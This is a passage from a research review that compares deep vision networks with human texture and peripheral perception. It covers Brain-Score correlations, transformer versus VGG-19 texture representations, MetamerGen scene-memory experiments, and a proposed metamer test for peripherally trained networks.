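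These labels are hard to match, so half of the maximum is a better result than it sounds. A photograph can be both striped and woven, and two striped surfaces can look completely different. The study did not measure how well people could sort the photographs by appearance without knowing the labels.

The amount of information also showed no clear relationship with Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition. The correlations ran from −0.26 to −0.03. With only 12 networks, these figures are very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to 0.48 for the correlation of −0.13 with the overall score. Five of the networks were versions of ResNet and three were versions of DenseNet, so there were fewer than 12 independent cases. The study shows that Brain-Score is not a dependable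 guide to texture perception, but it does not rule out a moderate relationship.

The other study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* by de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), measured human perception directly. In each trial, people saw three grey images for 200 milliseconds, at equal distances from the point of gaze, and picked the odd one out. The 51 participants saw photographs of textures and synthetic versions made with Portilla and Simoncelli's program, the Gatys method, or a much simpler program that produces patterns of black and white squares. They easily picked out the black and white patterns but often confused the other three kinds.

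The team then measured how similar each network's representations of the four kinds of image were. For three transformers, the representations were more similar for kinds that people confused than for kinds they could tell apart. For VGG-19, the only convolutional network in the study, similarity had no significant relationship with human accuracy.

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that transformers may capture human texture perception better than convolutional networks do. The evidence is limited because four kinds of image give only six pairs, and three of those include the black and white patterns. A network could therefore score well just by separating these patterns from everything else.

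The researchers also averaged each transformer's activations over all positions in the image, but they mention no such averaging for VGG-19. If they compared VGG-19's maps position by position, a synthetic texture would look unrelated to its source because its details had moved. This is especially likely for the Gatys textures, which are made by matching VGG-19's own Gram matrices. Those matrices ignore position, and by that measure the textures should be almost identical to the photographs in VGG-19. Averaging over positions in every network would show whether transformers have the advantage.

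### What people remember of a scene

MetamerGen, the diffusion model from Raina and colleagues that rebuilds a scene from a blurred copy and the details a viewer looked at, also produces images called metamers, but its test concerns understanding and memory. The 45 viewers moved their eyes freely, looking at between one and ten places, and then compared a second image with their memory of the scene. A viewer who missed a change may have seen the detail clearly and forgotten it, or may never have looked there. In the experiments with fixed gaze, a missed change is much more likely to reflect information lost in peripheral vision.

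Viewers judged 29.4% of the generated scenes to be the same as the original when the program used the places they had looked at. Another 12 people accepted 27.7% when it used randomly chosen places, which is not a significant difference. Where people looked may still affect which scenes they accept, since similarity in meaning predicted acceptance more consistently when the program used the viewer's own gaze. The image features in the main analysis explained only about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

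A follow-up with ten new viewers tested the program's two sources of information together and separately. Viewers accepted 54.5% of scenes made from both, 45.8% of those made from the blurred copy alone, and 8.4% of those made only from the details at the points of gaze. The overall layout evidently matters most for this task. The full program's rate was only 29.4% in the earlier experiment, so the rate can vary considerably between experiments. People differ in how readily they answer "same", and the mix of images they see may also influence them. An odd-one-out task largely avoids this problem because every trial has a correct answer.

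Researchers cannot use MetamerGen to test whether a texture transform imitates peripheral vision, because its blurred copy does not imitate crowding and the diffusion model then fills in plausible objects. Raina and colleagues also left out photographs containing people or printed text because the diffusion model often draws these badly, although text is one of the clearest cases of crowding.

### A metamer test for peripherally trained networks

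Nobody appears to have published metamer tests of networks trained on simulated peripheral images. In 2022, Harrington and Deza described training on texforms as work in progress and warned that making hundreds of thousands of them could take months. COCO-Periph now provides a suitable training set. The networks from Deza and Konkle's study would also suit a metamer test because their texture, blur and reference versions start with the same filters.

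If a model applies an image transform before the network, a metamer found by searching through both stages will contain the transform's distortions even if training changed nothing. To find out what the network learned, the researcher should match activations in the network alone, starting from undistorted photographs.

The choice of layer also matters because ResNet18 averages its final feature maps over all positions before classifying the image. A metamer of that average could have parts of the scene almost anywhere, and people might notice this at every eccentricity. An earlier layer keeps rough positions. A pilot experiment could find a layer whose metamers people detect on most but not all trials at 5°, so that accuracy can still fall at larger eccentricities.

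A researcher could use COCO-Periph to train separate networks on images for 5°, 10°, 15° and 20°, plus a reference network on the original photographs. If each network learns to ignore what people lose at the eccentricity it was trained on, the 20° network's metamers should be the easiest to tell from the originals near the centre of gaze, and people should have to look furthest away from them before confusing them with the originals. With Deza and colleagues' transform, the reference network should instead be trained on photographs passed through the encoder and decoder.

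On some trials, people would compare an original photograph with a metamer while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. On others, they would compare the network's metamer with a uniform TTM image of the same photograph, to test whether the two have lost the same information. Blurred photographs would be a further control, with the blur adjusted until people detect it as often as they detect the metamers at 5°. Matching the images by human accuracy avoids relying on DISTS.

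Peripheral training would have made a network more like human vision if the detectability of its metamers fell faster with eccentricity than that of the reference network's metamers and the blurred photographs. If detectability fell at the same rate for all three, any gain in robustness from the training would need another explanation.
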